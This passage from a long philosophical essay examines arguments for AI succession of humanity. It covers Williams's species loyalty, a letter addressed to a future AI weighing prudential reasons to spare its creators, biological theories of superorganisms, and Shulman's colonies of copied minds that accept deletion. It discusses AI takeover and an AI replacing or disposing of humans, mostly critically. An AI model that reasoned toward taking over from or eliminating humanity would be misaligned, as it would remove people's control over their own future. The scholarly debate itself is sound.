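- Time has no special importance. Knutzen objects that the welfare view would prefer one enormous happy generation to a trillion generations if the sums favoured it. Masny replies that completing science in fifty years would be just as meaningful as completing it in five thousand if equivalent numbers of people were equally engaged in it.

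Masny concludes that the argument from meaning closely resembles the argument from welfare, since both concern how much good extinction would prevent. He grants that this depends on whether collective meaning works like individual meaning, so Knutzen could reply that it doesn't.

If Masny is right, handing science over to AI looks worse for the humans who live through it. People who merely received the answers would have knowledge without active engagement, and their history would become less meaningful even if they were comfortable. But human extinction also looks easier to justify. If collective meaning is a good that any civilisation can produce, AIs might produce more of it than humans, and one could argue for replacing humanity to increase meaning rather than happiness. The best defence is Masny's suggestion, in a footnote, that perhaps a history needs only enough meaning, not as much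 as possible. A humanity that already had enough would then have no meaning-based reason to make way for a civilisation with more.

### Which side are you on?

The arguments so far look for something about humanity that makes it worth keeping, but Bernard Williams thought people could favour humans without finding any such thing. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Humans are simply more important to us. When we hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

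Defenders of impartiality often appeal to an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that taking on all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. He sees our inability to care equally about everything as a condition of staying sane rather than a prejudice we should correct.

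Williams then imagines benevolent aliens arriving who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They propose to rule us and to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist in the name of humanity. He says the resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already use. People rarely need to state it because no other animal on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

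Suppose the aliens, fair-minded and well informed, concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. Collaborators who had hoped to accept the aliens' rule but nothing worse might have to agree if they had promised to follow principles that any rational being could share, since their reluctance could be one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

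Williams's case closely resembles a handover to benevolent AI, and it applies whether the succession is slow or abrupt. But his question doesn't prove that the resisters are right. He shows that people may defend humanity without first proving its superiority, not that everyone must. If every living human freely sided with the machines, nobody would be left to object on his grounds, whereas Frick could still say that something valuable was about to disappear.

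Successionists reply that people have used "one of us" to excuse terrible exclusions, and that the charge of speciesism is meant to expose the same mistake. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against versions of this objection from Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu complains that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Arbitrariness alone proves little, since nobody chooses their parents, yet most people think they owe them something.

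Williams himself answers the comparison with racism in two ways. Racists who have to defend themselves seldom offer skin colour as a sufficient reason. They make false claims about intelligence or character, while people who say "it's a human being" don't have to invent another reason. He also points out that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back, whereas a white man who thought that was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced.

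The second part doesn't carry over to AI, because an AI can argue back. Williams saw this problem with his aliens, and wrote that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. So people who rely on him to resist succession owe AIs a hearing that they don't owe cattle. He also admits that group loyalty often brings lies and violence. Loyalty to humanity can justify refusing to be ruled or absorbed, but it is a poor excuse for cruelty to an AI that can suffer. Williams accepts that humans and aliens who couldn't share a life might agree to live apart and not attack each other.

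### A letter to the successor

An AI that doesn't see itself as human has no reason to spare humans out of loyalty. Chakrabarti (2025) therefore addresses a future AI directly in the *Epistle to the Successor*, giving it reasons to spare humans that don't assume humans are special. The letter updates a 2023 appeal by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Chakrabarti hopes the letter will end up in AI training data.

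Many of the reasons for an AI to keep humanity are about prudence. An AI that keeps humans can still discover later why they were worth keeping, whereas bringing them back would take a lot of resources and they would be unlikely to trust it. The AI might be in a simulation that its makers built to test it. It might one day meet aliens who judge it by how it treated its creators, or another powerful AI that is on humanity's side. It will probably also create agents of its own, and since nothing travels faster than light, it won't be able to control the distant ones closely. A norm against eliminating one's creators would then protect it too.

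These possibilities may be remote, but Chakrabarti argues that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose an AI could otherwise use all the Sun's light, and that some stronger power would take everything from it if it killed its makers. Giving up the Earth's share would be worthwhile if the chance of such a punishment were greater than one in two billion.

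Arguments from tiny probabilities can also count against keeping humanity. Some other alien might despise an AI that wasted sunlight on its makers, or might regard humans as a danger. Only the difference between the chances of benefit and harm matters, and nobody knows how to estimate it. The reasons also may not last, since an AI that had explored its surroundings, found no rivals and learned all it wanted from humans would have much less cause for caution. The norm of preserving one's creators is more durable, because it applies as long as the AI expects to create something that might overpower it, but it protects the AI only if those later agents follow its example.

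Cohen's attitude would protect people better than fear of aliens would. Someone can value an old cathedral without belonging to its religion, and an AI could value humanity in the same way, as a particular thing it did not want to lose. Chakrabarti comes close to this in describing the Earth as a garden, but then suggests the AI could use the garden to impress the aliens.

In the letter, Chakrabarti asks for less than most defenders of humanity want: only a deferral, perhaps for hundreds of years, and for the AI to consult a reasonably large number of reflective humans before it decides. The letter's definition of "Replace" covers killing and enslaving people, making them suffer more than they do now, and ruining the environment they need. It deliberately excludes controlling the future of the accessible universe, provided that this carries only a minimal chance of those harms. An AI could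 therefore grant every request in the letter and still take over from humanity as the main influence on the future.

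## What makes a colony a single organism

An ant colony, like a company, may outlive many generations of its workers. Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether it is a society of animals or a single animal. The answer depends largely on how far the members' reproductive interests coincide.

### Three colonies

The Portuguese man of war, which looks like a jellyfish with a sail, consists of hundreds of smaller bodies, as Lenzen (2019) explains in *Tamed Conflict*. It is a siphonophore, the standard example of a colony organism, an organism whose units are each built like an individual animal. One fertilised egg grows into the first unit, or zooid. Growth zones then bud off more zooids, which are genetically identical and stay attached. Some species grow to more than 30 metres, according to *Improved phylogenetic resolution within Siphonophora (Cnidaria) with implications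 for trait evolution*. Some zooids catch prey, others digest it and others reproduce, and food passes between them through a shared gut. Zooids work much like organs but differ in origin, because each corresponds to a free-living polyp or medusa, as *Evolution of Gene Expression across Species and Specialized Zooids in Siphonophora* explains. An organ such as the heart does not correspond to any free-living animal.

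The ants in a colony are not physically connected, but the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911) that a colony is a real organism and not merely like one. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that obtains food, produces similar systems, and protects itself and its offspring. A colony does all three as a unit. Biologists divide an animal into the germ line, which produces the next generation, and the soma, which is the rest of the body and dies with the animal. In a colony, the queen and the winged males and females are the germ line, and the workers are the soma. A young queen who loses her workers can rear new ones if she has enough fat left, which Wheeler compared to regeneration.

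Nobody directs any of this, since the queen lays eggs but doesn't govern. Wheeler agreed with Solomon that ants have "neither guide, overseer nor ruler". He found Maurice Maeterlinck's poetic account of a "spirit of the hive" charming. But he mocked the biologist Hans Driesch for supposing that a non-physical agency, the "entelechy", controls what organisms do, and he thought the idea useless for explaining an ant colony.

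Wheeler estimated that workers live three or four years at most, a queen ten to thirteen, and a colony thirty or forty. Workers are easy to replace, but a colony that loses its queen usually dwindles unless a fertile daughter takes her place. In some colonies, a parasitic queen of another species enters the nest, the resident queen dies, and the workers adopt the intruder and raise her young. As the old workers die, the colony comes to consist entirely of her species. Although the nest stays active throughout, Wheeler compared this to a graft, in which one organism grows on the body of another, and did not regard it as the old colony continuing.

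The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* spends most of its life as single cells that eat bacteria in the soil. When food runs out, 10,000 to 100,000 of them crawl together and form a slug, which moves to a new place. About a fifth of the cells then die to form a stalk. The rest become spores, which the stalk lifts to where a passing insect may pick them up. The cells need not be related. According to *Altruism and social cheating in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (2000), different clones from one field population mixed readily, and in half the mixtures one clone clearly cheated the other by contributing less than its share of the stalk and so taking more than its share of the spores.

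### Hamilton's rule

Stalk cells leave no offspring, and neither do most ant workers, so it is puzzling that natural selection has not eliminated whatever makes them sacrifice themselves. The biologist William Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. A gene for helping can spread if the individuals who receive the help tend to carry it too. The condition is:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the helper's genes. Suppose the helper gives up one offspring so that the recipient can have three more.

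| Recipient | r | r × b | Does a gene for helping spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Full sibling | ½ | 1.5 | yes |
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | no |

If the benefit were only 1.5, natural selection would still favour helping a clone, but not a sibling, because half of 1.5 is less than 1. It would not favour helping a stranger, however large the benefit, unless the helper also gained, for example because the stranger helped in return.

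The rule easily explains siphonophores. A zooid that only catches prey loses nothing genetically by never reproducing, because the colony's eggs carry the same genes as its own would.

Ants are harder to explain, because workers are not clones of the queen. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where a queen mated with a single male for life. Her daughters were then as closely related, on average, to their siblings as to their own offspring. If a daughter could raise even slightly more siblings than offspring, she would spread more of her genes by staying at home to help.

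Even so, the interests of a queen and her workers don't fully coincide. Male ants hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker is related by ¾ to her full sisters but only ¼ to her brothers. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. Selection therefore favours workers who raise more sisters than would be best for the queen. Strassmann and Queller (2007) describe other conflicts in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*. Potential queens compete to head the colony, and some workers try to produce sons while others try to stop them.

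### Selection within groups and between them

A cheat can do better than its neighbours while making the whole group do worse. In the early 1970s, the American geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects. For groups of equal size, it can take this form:

Δp = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

Δp is the change in the share of cooperators from one generation to the next. For member j of group i, pᵢⱼ is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it cheats, and wᵢⱼ is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The averages for group i are pᵢ and wᵢ. A covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average over all groups. Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) measures selection between groups, and is positive when groups with more cooperators have more offspring. E[Cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)] measures selection within groups, and is negative when cheats have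 more offspring than the cooperators around them.

Suppose there are two groups of ten, and everyone would have one offspring if nobody cooperated. Each cooperator gives up one offspring but adds half an offspring to the total of every member of its group, including itself.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
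| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring per cheat | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups, yet their overall share rises because the group with more of them has more than twice as many offspring as the other. In Price's equation, selection between groups contributes +0.120 and selection within them −0.053, so the overall share rises by 0.067. If the groups start with six and four cooperators instead, the contributions are +0.013 and −0.080, and the overall share falls to 43 per cent. Individuals behave the same way in both cases, but cooperation fails in the second because cooperators no longer live mostly with each other.

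Slime moulds show the same conflict. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, studied a mutant that beat normal cells in every mixture they tried but produced few or no spores on its own. They calculated that it could spread only where relatedness within groups was below about 0.25. Relatedness in wild fruiting bodies (the stalks with their spores) averaged 0.975. They also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies and found no mutants of this kind.

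Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success*, found that stalks were about 1.6 millimetres tall without obligate cheats, and about 0.13 millimetres shorter for every extra 10 per cent of cheats in the mixture. Shorter stalks probably spread fewer spores, which would be a problem for the cheats even when they have cooperators to exploit. Medina and colleagues did not test spore dispersal, but an earlier experiment found that fruit flies carried fewer spores from flattened fruiting bodies.

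Biologists disagree about whether selection between groups (group selection) adds anything to Hamilton's explanation (kin selection). In the example with two groups, the average cooperator lives in a group that is 68 per cent cooperators, and the average cheat lives in one that is 32 per cent cooperators. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within groups. A cooperator gives its group five offspring and gives up one of its own. Since 0.36 × 5 is 1.8, which is more than one, Hamilton's rule correctly predicts that cooperation will spread. When the groups start with six and four cooperators, relatedness is 0.04, and the rule correctly predicts that cooperation will decline.

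David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson argued in 2007 that biologists should rebuild the theory of social behaviour around groups. *Capturing the superorganism* (Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, 2009) holds that kin selection and group selection describe the same process, and that group selection is harder to apply to real organisms. Where the two theories give the same results, the dispute is about which one shows the causes better. If some groups happen to contain more animals with good eyesight, Price's equation counts part of their success as selection between groups, even if the animals never affect each other. Group selection seems to be a helpful way of looking at kin selection rather than an additional force. It also cannot show by itself that a group is an organism, because in the example of cheats and cooperators, selection between groups outweighs selection within them while cheats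 are still gaining on cooperators in both groups.

### Two tests for an organism

David Queller and Joan Strassmann define organisms by how their parts behave. In *Beyond society* (2009), they propose that the parts of an organism cooperate a great deal and have almost no conflicts. These are separate requirements. Strassmann says in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a news release about the paper, that the opposite of high cooperation is not conflict but the absence of cooperation. That gives four kinds of group, with examples from a talk by Queller and Strassmann, *What is an organism?*

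| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organism: man of war, honeybee colony | Society: bean plant and its root bacteria, human city |
| **Little cooperation** | Simple group: clone of ordinary aphids | Competitors: lion and gazelle |

For Queller and Strassmann, the parts of an organism can be physically separate, genetically different or even from different species. They count a honeybee colony as an organism, as well as the pair formed when a male anglerfish fuses with an unrelated female, which happens in some deep-sea species. A lichen, which is a fungus living with algae or bacteria, also counts.

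One weakness of the test is that "almost no conflicts" is a matter of degree. *Contextual organismality* also objects that placing a group at a single point on such a chart treats it as if it never changed. For example, the 2000 study called the fruiting stage of slime moulds a society, but Queller and Strassmann's chart places them among the organisms. Both could be right, since a fruiting body made of one clone has much less conflict than one in which several clones compete.

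Gardner and Grafen's test is about what evolution has shaped the group to do. Biologists often predict an animal's behaviour by treating it as if it were trying to spread its genes, whether or not it wants anything. Gardner and Grafen asked when biologists can treat a group as if it were trying to have as many offspring as possible. They described the group's task as choosing the best of the forms and behaviours available to it, and looked for six links between that task and Price's equation. One link, for example, is that no new gene can spread if every group is already doing as well as possible.

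All six links hold when a group is a clone, because its members have no genetic differences for selection within the group to act on. Four hold when members differ genetically but something suppresses all competition between them, so that each can expect the same reproductive success. The other two fail in that case because a better group might need a particular combination of genes, and rare individuals with those genes might never end up in the same group. If members differ and can still compete, none holds. A group can therefore be treated as maximising its own success only when there is no selection within it, and this treatment is only partly justified when that depends on suppressing competition.

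No real species meets this condition perfectly. Gardner and Grafen think that biologists can still treat a group this way if internal competition has a negligible effect, as in honeybees. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers destroy nearly all of them. This policing need not have evolved for the good of the colony. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. A worker has a relatedness of ¼ to the queen's sons but only ⅛ to a half-sister's sons, so she spreads more of her own genes by destroying the half-sister's eggs. Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing helps make the colony a unit, rather than evolving after the colony had become one.

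Their original model did not separate queens from workers, so it left out the colonies Wheeler had in mind. Twyman and Gardner (2026) added this division in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*. They found that all six links hold if a colony has one queen and completely sterile workers. The workers need not be close relatives of the queen, but if their genes affect the colony, they must be related to her to some degree, or selection could not act on their contribution. Biologists have found these rare colonies only among some stingless bees and some ants. If workers can lay eggs or a second queen joins the colony, all six links fail. The model also omits disputes over the ratio of males to females, which can continue even among sterile workers.

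The two tests usually agree, but they can give different results. A clone of ordinary aphids on a rose stem passes Gardner and Grafen's test because its members have identical genetic interests, yet it fails Queller and Strassmann's because the aphids do very little together. Shared interests make it possible for a group to become an organism, but its members also have to divide the work. Some social aphids do, and Queller and Strassmann count their clones as organisms even though the insects are not physically joined.

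### From cells to bodies

Every animal is descended from cells that once lived alone. The shift to multicellular life was a major transition, an evolutionary change in which formerly independent units come to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. Multicellular life has evolved more than twenty times, according to *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, and in most cases the cells were clones or passed through a single-cell stage in each generation.

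The single-cell stage, which in animals is the fertilised egg, protects the body against cheats. If a mutation makes a skin cell divide too fast, the resulting tumour may outgrow the cells around it, but it dies with the body. If the same mutation occurs in an egg, every cell of the offspring carries it, leaving no normal cells to exploit. An offspring made entirely of cheats is unlikely to survive. The protection isn't perfect, since Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer whose cells spread from one animal to another.

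Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) tested the importance of relatedness in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*. They let two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa* evolve, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. Cheats spread in the lines that could fuse, and the average spore yield fell to about a third. Cooperation remained high in the lines that could not.

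Insect colonies were harder to form than multicellular organisms, because even full siblings differ genetically. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that conflict played no part in the origin of multicellular life, where the first groups were clones, but probably played a part in the origin of insect colonies with a worker caste.

Transitions can also unite unrelated partners. The mitochondria that supply energy to human cells descend from free-living bacteria. They and their hosts came to depend on each other for survival, and an egg passes on mitochondria along with the mother's genes, so a mitochondrion that killed its host would usually destroy its own route into the next generation. The interests of mitochondria and their hosts still differ in one respect, because fathers hardly ever pass on mitochondria. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the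 production of pollen, which would not carry them, so the plant can put more of its resources into the seeds that do.

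## Whether human society, with or without AI, is such an organism

Most of the cells in a human body die and new ones replace them while the body lives on. Nobody mourns the old skin cells, because the person is still there. One argument for AI succession applies the same reasoning to civilisation. People have always died and been replaced by others, while science, law and trade carried on. If machines replaced people one by one, perhaps civilisation would survive as a body survives the replacement of its cells.

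The argument works only if human society resembles an organism closely enough to count as a single continuing thing, and if replacing people is as harmless as replacing cells.

### Spencer's social organism

Plato compared the classes of a city to the parts of a mind, and Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an artificial man. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), tried to base the comparison on biology. He complained that Plato and Hobbes both thought of society as something people build on purpose, like a watch, whereas he thought it grew. No ruler had ordered Lancashire to make cotton and Staffordshire to make pottery, yet people in each had come to rely on the other's work.

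Spencer argued that societies resemble organisms in four ways. Both start small and grow, both become more complicated, their parts come to depend on one another, and the whole outlives its parts. The last is an early form of the cell-replacement argument, since he observed that a firm or a town carries on its work after everyone in it has changed. He also compared the specialised units of the Portuguese man of war to the different occupations in a civilised nation.

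He also found four differences. Societies have no definite shape, their members are not physically joined, and the members can move about. He thought these three unimportant, since many plants have no definite shape either, and a merchant who travels leaves someone behind to mind the shop. The fourth was that every member of a society can feel, whereas in most animals only the nervous system does. Spencer tried to minimise this difference too, by claiming that labourers feel less than educated people, but he still concluded that nobody may sacrifice citizens to some supposed good of the state. He reasoned that the rest of an animal's body may rightly serve its nervous system, because that is where its happiness and misery lie, but a society has no such centre. He therefore believed that society is an organism but rejected the moral that a successionist would draw from this.

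The similarities he points to don't prove much, because other things share them. English began small, grew more complicated and has outlasted its first speakers, and its words depend on its grammar, but few people would call it an organism. A human city has too much internal conflict to count as an organism by the tests biologists now use.

### Is humanity becoming a superorganism?

*The Superorganism Account of Human Sociality* (Kesebir, 2011) concludes that humans can show each of the properties of a superorganism, partly and flexibly. People show these properties more when they identify with a group, especially when the group is under threat, which helps explain why a president's popularity often jumps at the start of a war. The jump seldom lasts, whereas bees cooperate with their colony throughout their lives.

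The psychologist Steven Pinker is more sceptical. In an essay that Farnam Street quotes, he supposes that a bee stings an invader, and dies, as naturally as she feeds on nectar. He denies that people volunteer just as instinctively to advance into machine-gun fire, and says humans are "nothing like bees". Armies have often needed conscription and harsh punishments for deserters, which supports his view.

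A bolder case for a human superorganism rests on culture instead of instinct. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (2025), argue that people increasingly owe their traits to their group's culture rather than their parents' genes, and that this will eventually make groups the main units of human evolution. They compare the speed of the two kinds of inheritance with a formula from animal breeding:

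ΔZ = h² × S / G

ΔZ is the yearly change in a trait, S is how far those who pass the trait on differ from the average, h² is the share of that difference that the next generation inherits, and G is the number of years between generations. If S and h² are the same for genes and culture, but a human generation takes 25 years while people pass on a useful skill after one year, culture changes the trait 25 times as fast. For example, a gene that helps people digest milk could take thousands of years to spread, but people who lack the necessary enzyme can take it in a pill.

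Waring and Wood's evidence includes farming, which left early farmers less healthy, although farming states were strong enough to spread over most of the world. Farming therefore helped groups even though it harmed their average member. Their modern examples come mostly from medicine. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so natural selection no longer removes the genes that make birth dangerous, and a daughter born by caesarean is more likely to need one herself. Each generation may then depend a little more on hospitals, which no individual could provide alone. Waring, quoted in ScienceAlert, asks people to consider whether their genes or their country matters more for how their lives turn out.

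Waring and Wood propose to measure the transition partly by how much of the variation in people's fitness comes from differences between groups. Suppose people average two surviving children in one country and four in another of the same size, and the variance within each country is 3. The variance between the countries is 1, so groups account for 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the total. If better medicine cut the variance within each country to 1, the groups' share would rise to a half, even if nobody in either country became more cooperative or less free to leave. The measure shows how much people's fates depend on the group they live in, and prisoners' fates depend on their group just as those of cells in a body do. Even so, Waring and Wood estimate that the transition is a long way from complete.

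Several features of human life make it harder for society to become such an organism. Most people in a large country are strangers with a relatedness close to zero, and nearly all of them can have children of their own, so natural selection can still favour those who do well at their neighbours' expense. People also fight, go on strike and sue each other, and migration keeps mixing the groups. The biologist Stephen Stearns has suggested that the human transition stalled partway for reasons like these. Waring and Wood reply that cultures can stay distinct while genes mix, because newcomers take on the local culture. That is often true, but someone who adopts one culture can later adopt another, whereas a zooid can't leave one siphonophore and join a second.

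It is also hard to say what the larger organism would be. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) describes one theory in which it is a tribe with its own culture, and such tribes have existed for at least half a million years. In another theory it describes, whole societies are gradually turning into crude organisms. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, points out that a cell belongs to one organ in one body, while he might belong at once to his family, his tennis club, his university department and Costco, which overlap instead of fitting inside each other.

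McShea adds that human specialists can change jobs. They also keep all their organs, whereas the members in earlier transitions usually lost parts. Mitochondria lost many of their genes after they moved into larger cells, and animal cells have fewer internal parts than single-celled organisms that live on their own. McShea means only to raise doubts, since humans might have become parts of a larger individual by a route that no other species took.

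Societies also seldom reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, contrasts them with beehives, which produce daughter hives that resemble the parent. He says a human society that expands and replaces another is more like grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. Spencer compared a tribe that splits in two to a hydra, a small freshwater animal that reproduces by budding, but the two halves of a tribe can marry outsiders and copy their neighbours. For human groups to evolve as hives do, a few people would have to do all the breeding while everyone else stayed childless. Rainey calls this prospect "truly horrific" and thinks it extremely unlikely.

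Humanity as a whole is a worse candidate than any country. Selection can shape hives because there are many of them and some do better than others, but there is only one humanity. Waring and Wood also predict that cultural groups will become more distinct, which may lead to more conflict when resources are short. If they are right, countries may come to resemble ant colonies, and humanity would resemble a group of rival colonies.

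### Cells and people

Even if all these objections fail and humanity is one organism, machines couldn't replace people as harmlessly as new cells replace old ones, because a skin cell has no welfare to lose. A surgeon can destroy a million of a patient's cells to save her life without wronging anyone, but a government that killed a million citizens to strengthen the nation would have murdered them, even if the nation then prospered.

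Even in a body, the cells that matter most to a person's experience are mostly not replaced. Skin cells last a few weeks, but most nerve cells in the cerebral cortex are about as old as the person. Every member of a society can feel, so each is more like a nerve cell than a skin cell. If the comparison holds, it is a reason to be very slow to replace people.

A successionist can answer that people die anyway, so machines could replace them without murder. But it also matters what replaces them. New skin cells descend from the body's own cells and carry its genes. If cells of another species replaced a body's cells one by one, doctors would call it an infection. Wheeler likewise denied that an ant colony lives on once a parasitic queen's offspring have replaced its workers.

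AI does come from humanity, unlike the parasitic queen, but descent is not enough either. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a cancer that began in one dog and has spread between dogs ever since, as an example of how something produced inside a lineage can break away and evolve on its own. The tumour is thousands of years old and carries that first dog's genes, but we wouldn't say the dog is still alive. Whether an AI civilisation would be more like new skin or the tumour depends on what it carried on from humanity, and we can't settle that by comparing humanity to a body.

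### Humans as part of a larger mind

Rainey thinks people are more likely to form a new organism with AI than with one another. He describes an experiment that shows how unrelated partners could become a unit. Two strains of bacteria, one glowing green and the other red, lived together in 60 small wells. Every two days the experimenters discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, an even mixture of the two, both strains survived. The experimenters' rule had made each strain's survival depend on the other's, and Rainey expects that the strains would eventually evolve ways of staying together without it.

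A law could do the same for people and AI by requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI devices onto a new device for each child. Person-and-AI pairs that did well would leave more pairs like themselves, so natural selection would act on the pair. Over many generations, people might come to depend on their AIs as completely as human cells depend on mitochondria. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what parents passed on.

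Each of these new organisms would contain one person and one AI, so the change would not unite humanity. It would also be slow, because people take decades to have children, while companies replace AI models within months. Most people now use AI that a few companies run centrally and that nobody inherits. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* says that such systems can alter how selection acts on people but do not reproduce along with them, and so do not form a new individual. Evolving as a unit would also not be enough for a person and an AI to think as one, since *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats that as a separate question about how the pair is organised.

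Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, thinks life makes its great leaps in complexity when organisms that have lived side by side combine, according to a blogger's account of one of his talks, *what is intelligence*. The ancestors of mitochondria combined with their hosts in this way, which biologists call symbiogenesis. The blogger infers that people working with AI will replace those without it, which is not much better than replacement by AI alone.

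In *2025 10 20 conversation with plex*, Tang and plex (2025) debated whether people could live inside a larger mind on such terms. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, pointed out that a mitochondrion still has some agency inside the cell that represents it. Plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade, replied that humans would be "an unnecessary appendage", because larger minds that stopped consulting them would beat those that continued to. Plex added that even if every such mind had to keep 100,000 conscious humans, competition would produce whatever arrangement met that rule with the fewest resources.

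Mitochondria have lasted because their hosts need them, but at least one microbe, from the gut of a chinchilla, lost them completely after acquiring another way to do an essential job they once did. People would face the same danger once AI no longer needed them. Tang would therefore build limited AI systems that each care for a particular community and help its members make decisions together. Plex doubted the limits would hold, since companies could earn more from AI without such limits. But both wanted a stable system at the top that could stop the worst outcomes, so human survival inside a larger mind would depend on something like a government as well as on symbiosis.

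Some people would go further and have AI serve the human superorganism. In *The Superorganism Model for Aligning AI*, peteroldani (2025) argues that since people disagree about what is good for them, AI should aim to expand society's power to act, as people did when they learned to cure diseases and reach the Moon. Moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected the post as probably machine-written, so it is poor evidence of what AI researchers think, but its central mistake is easy to make. The post claims that the superorganism consists of functions, such as education and food distribution, rather than of humans. An AI that accepted this would have no reason to keep people once machines performed the functions better. The post says that humans would go on supplying the desires that AI carries out, but the goal of expanding society's power to act does not guarantee this.

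### Colonies of copied minds

Artificial minds might fit the colony model much better than people do. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

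Emulations that accepted deletion would be extremely productive. A firm could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, start a new copy from that file for each short task, and delete the new copy when the task was done. It could try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best pupil and delete the rest. No copy would last long enough for experience to change its aims much. Shulman expects cheap copying to push wages down to the cost of running an emulation. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that refused deletion could not afford to keep running.

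Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. A person who holds this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, as long as another copy carried on. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country.

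A superorganism of this kind would be dangerous to its neighbours. Shulman imagines a state that could destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could restore its numbers in about 3.3 doublings, or less than seven weeks if its population doubled every two weeks.

Identical copies of an AI meet the clone condition far better than humans do, because they start with no inherited differences for selection to act on. A company can already run thousands of copies of one language model and end each when its task is done. An AI successor might therefore be a colony even though humanity is not.

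But identical minds need not share an aim, since two copies of a selfish man would each want the last seat in the lifeboat. Over millions of years, natural selection has favoured zooids that serve their clones, but newly copied minds would have no such history. Shulman answers that firms would choose people already willing to make the sacrifice and then strengthen that willingness by training. He adds that even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about each other.

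Copies would also share their blind spots. Ainsworth, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) found that human groups do better when their members remain distinct individuals, and that such members loaf less and are more likely to share what they know. A colony of identical minds might agree too easily, and an argument that corrupted one could also corrupt the rest.

If the copies did stay loyal, they could keep agreements that human states can't. Shulman describes two rival powers forming joint teams of inspectors, with copies from each side. The teams would search both countries for forbidden weapons. To keep inspectors from carrying off either side's secrets, they would send only short public messages and regularly return to an earlier saved state. Many superorganisms could join such a scheme and act almost as one. Shulman notes that the same methods could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny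 permanent. If the copies were conscious, Spencer's objection would apply to them too, because the colony's success would not make up for its members' misery.

Teams of AI agents already divide their work much as a colony does. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. The agents didn't need to care about the theorem or about one another to do this. A human had given them the task, and an agent could not easily fake its share because a proof checker rejects steps that don't follow. A building crew can likewise finish a house even if every worker came for the wages. Better evidence of a shared goal would come from how the agents behaved when one could do well by spoiling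 another's work, or when nobody had told them what to do next.

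## Evolution, markets and cultures as optimisers

Evolution produced the eye, markets produced the price of bread and cultures produced the English language, all without anyone planning the result. If a process can have a goal that none of its participants holds, humanity might have such a goal, and building AI might be part of it. Successionists who talk about humanity's purpose would then not need to identify a mind that decides for eight billion people. But they would have to show that such processes have goals, and that these goals give people a reason to pursue them.

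### Three tests

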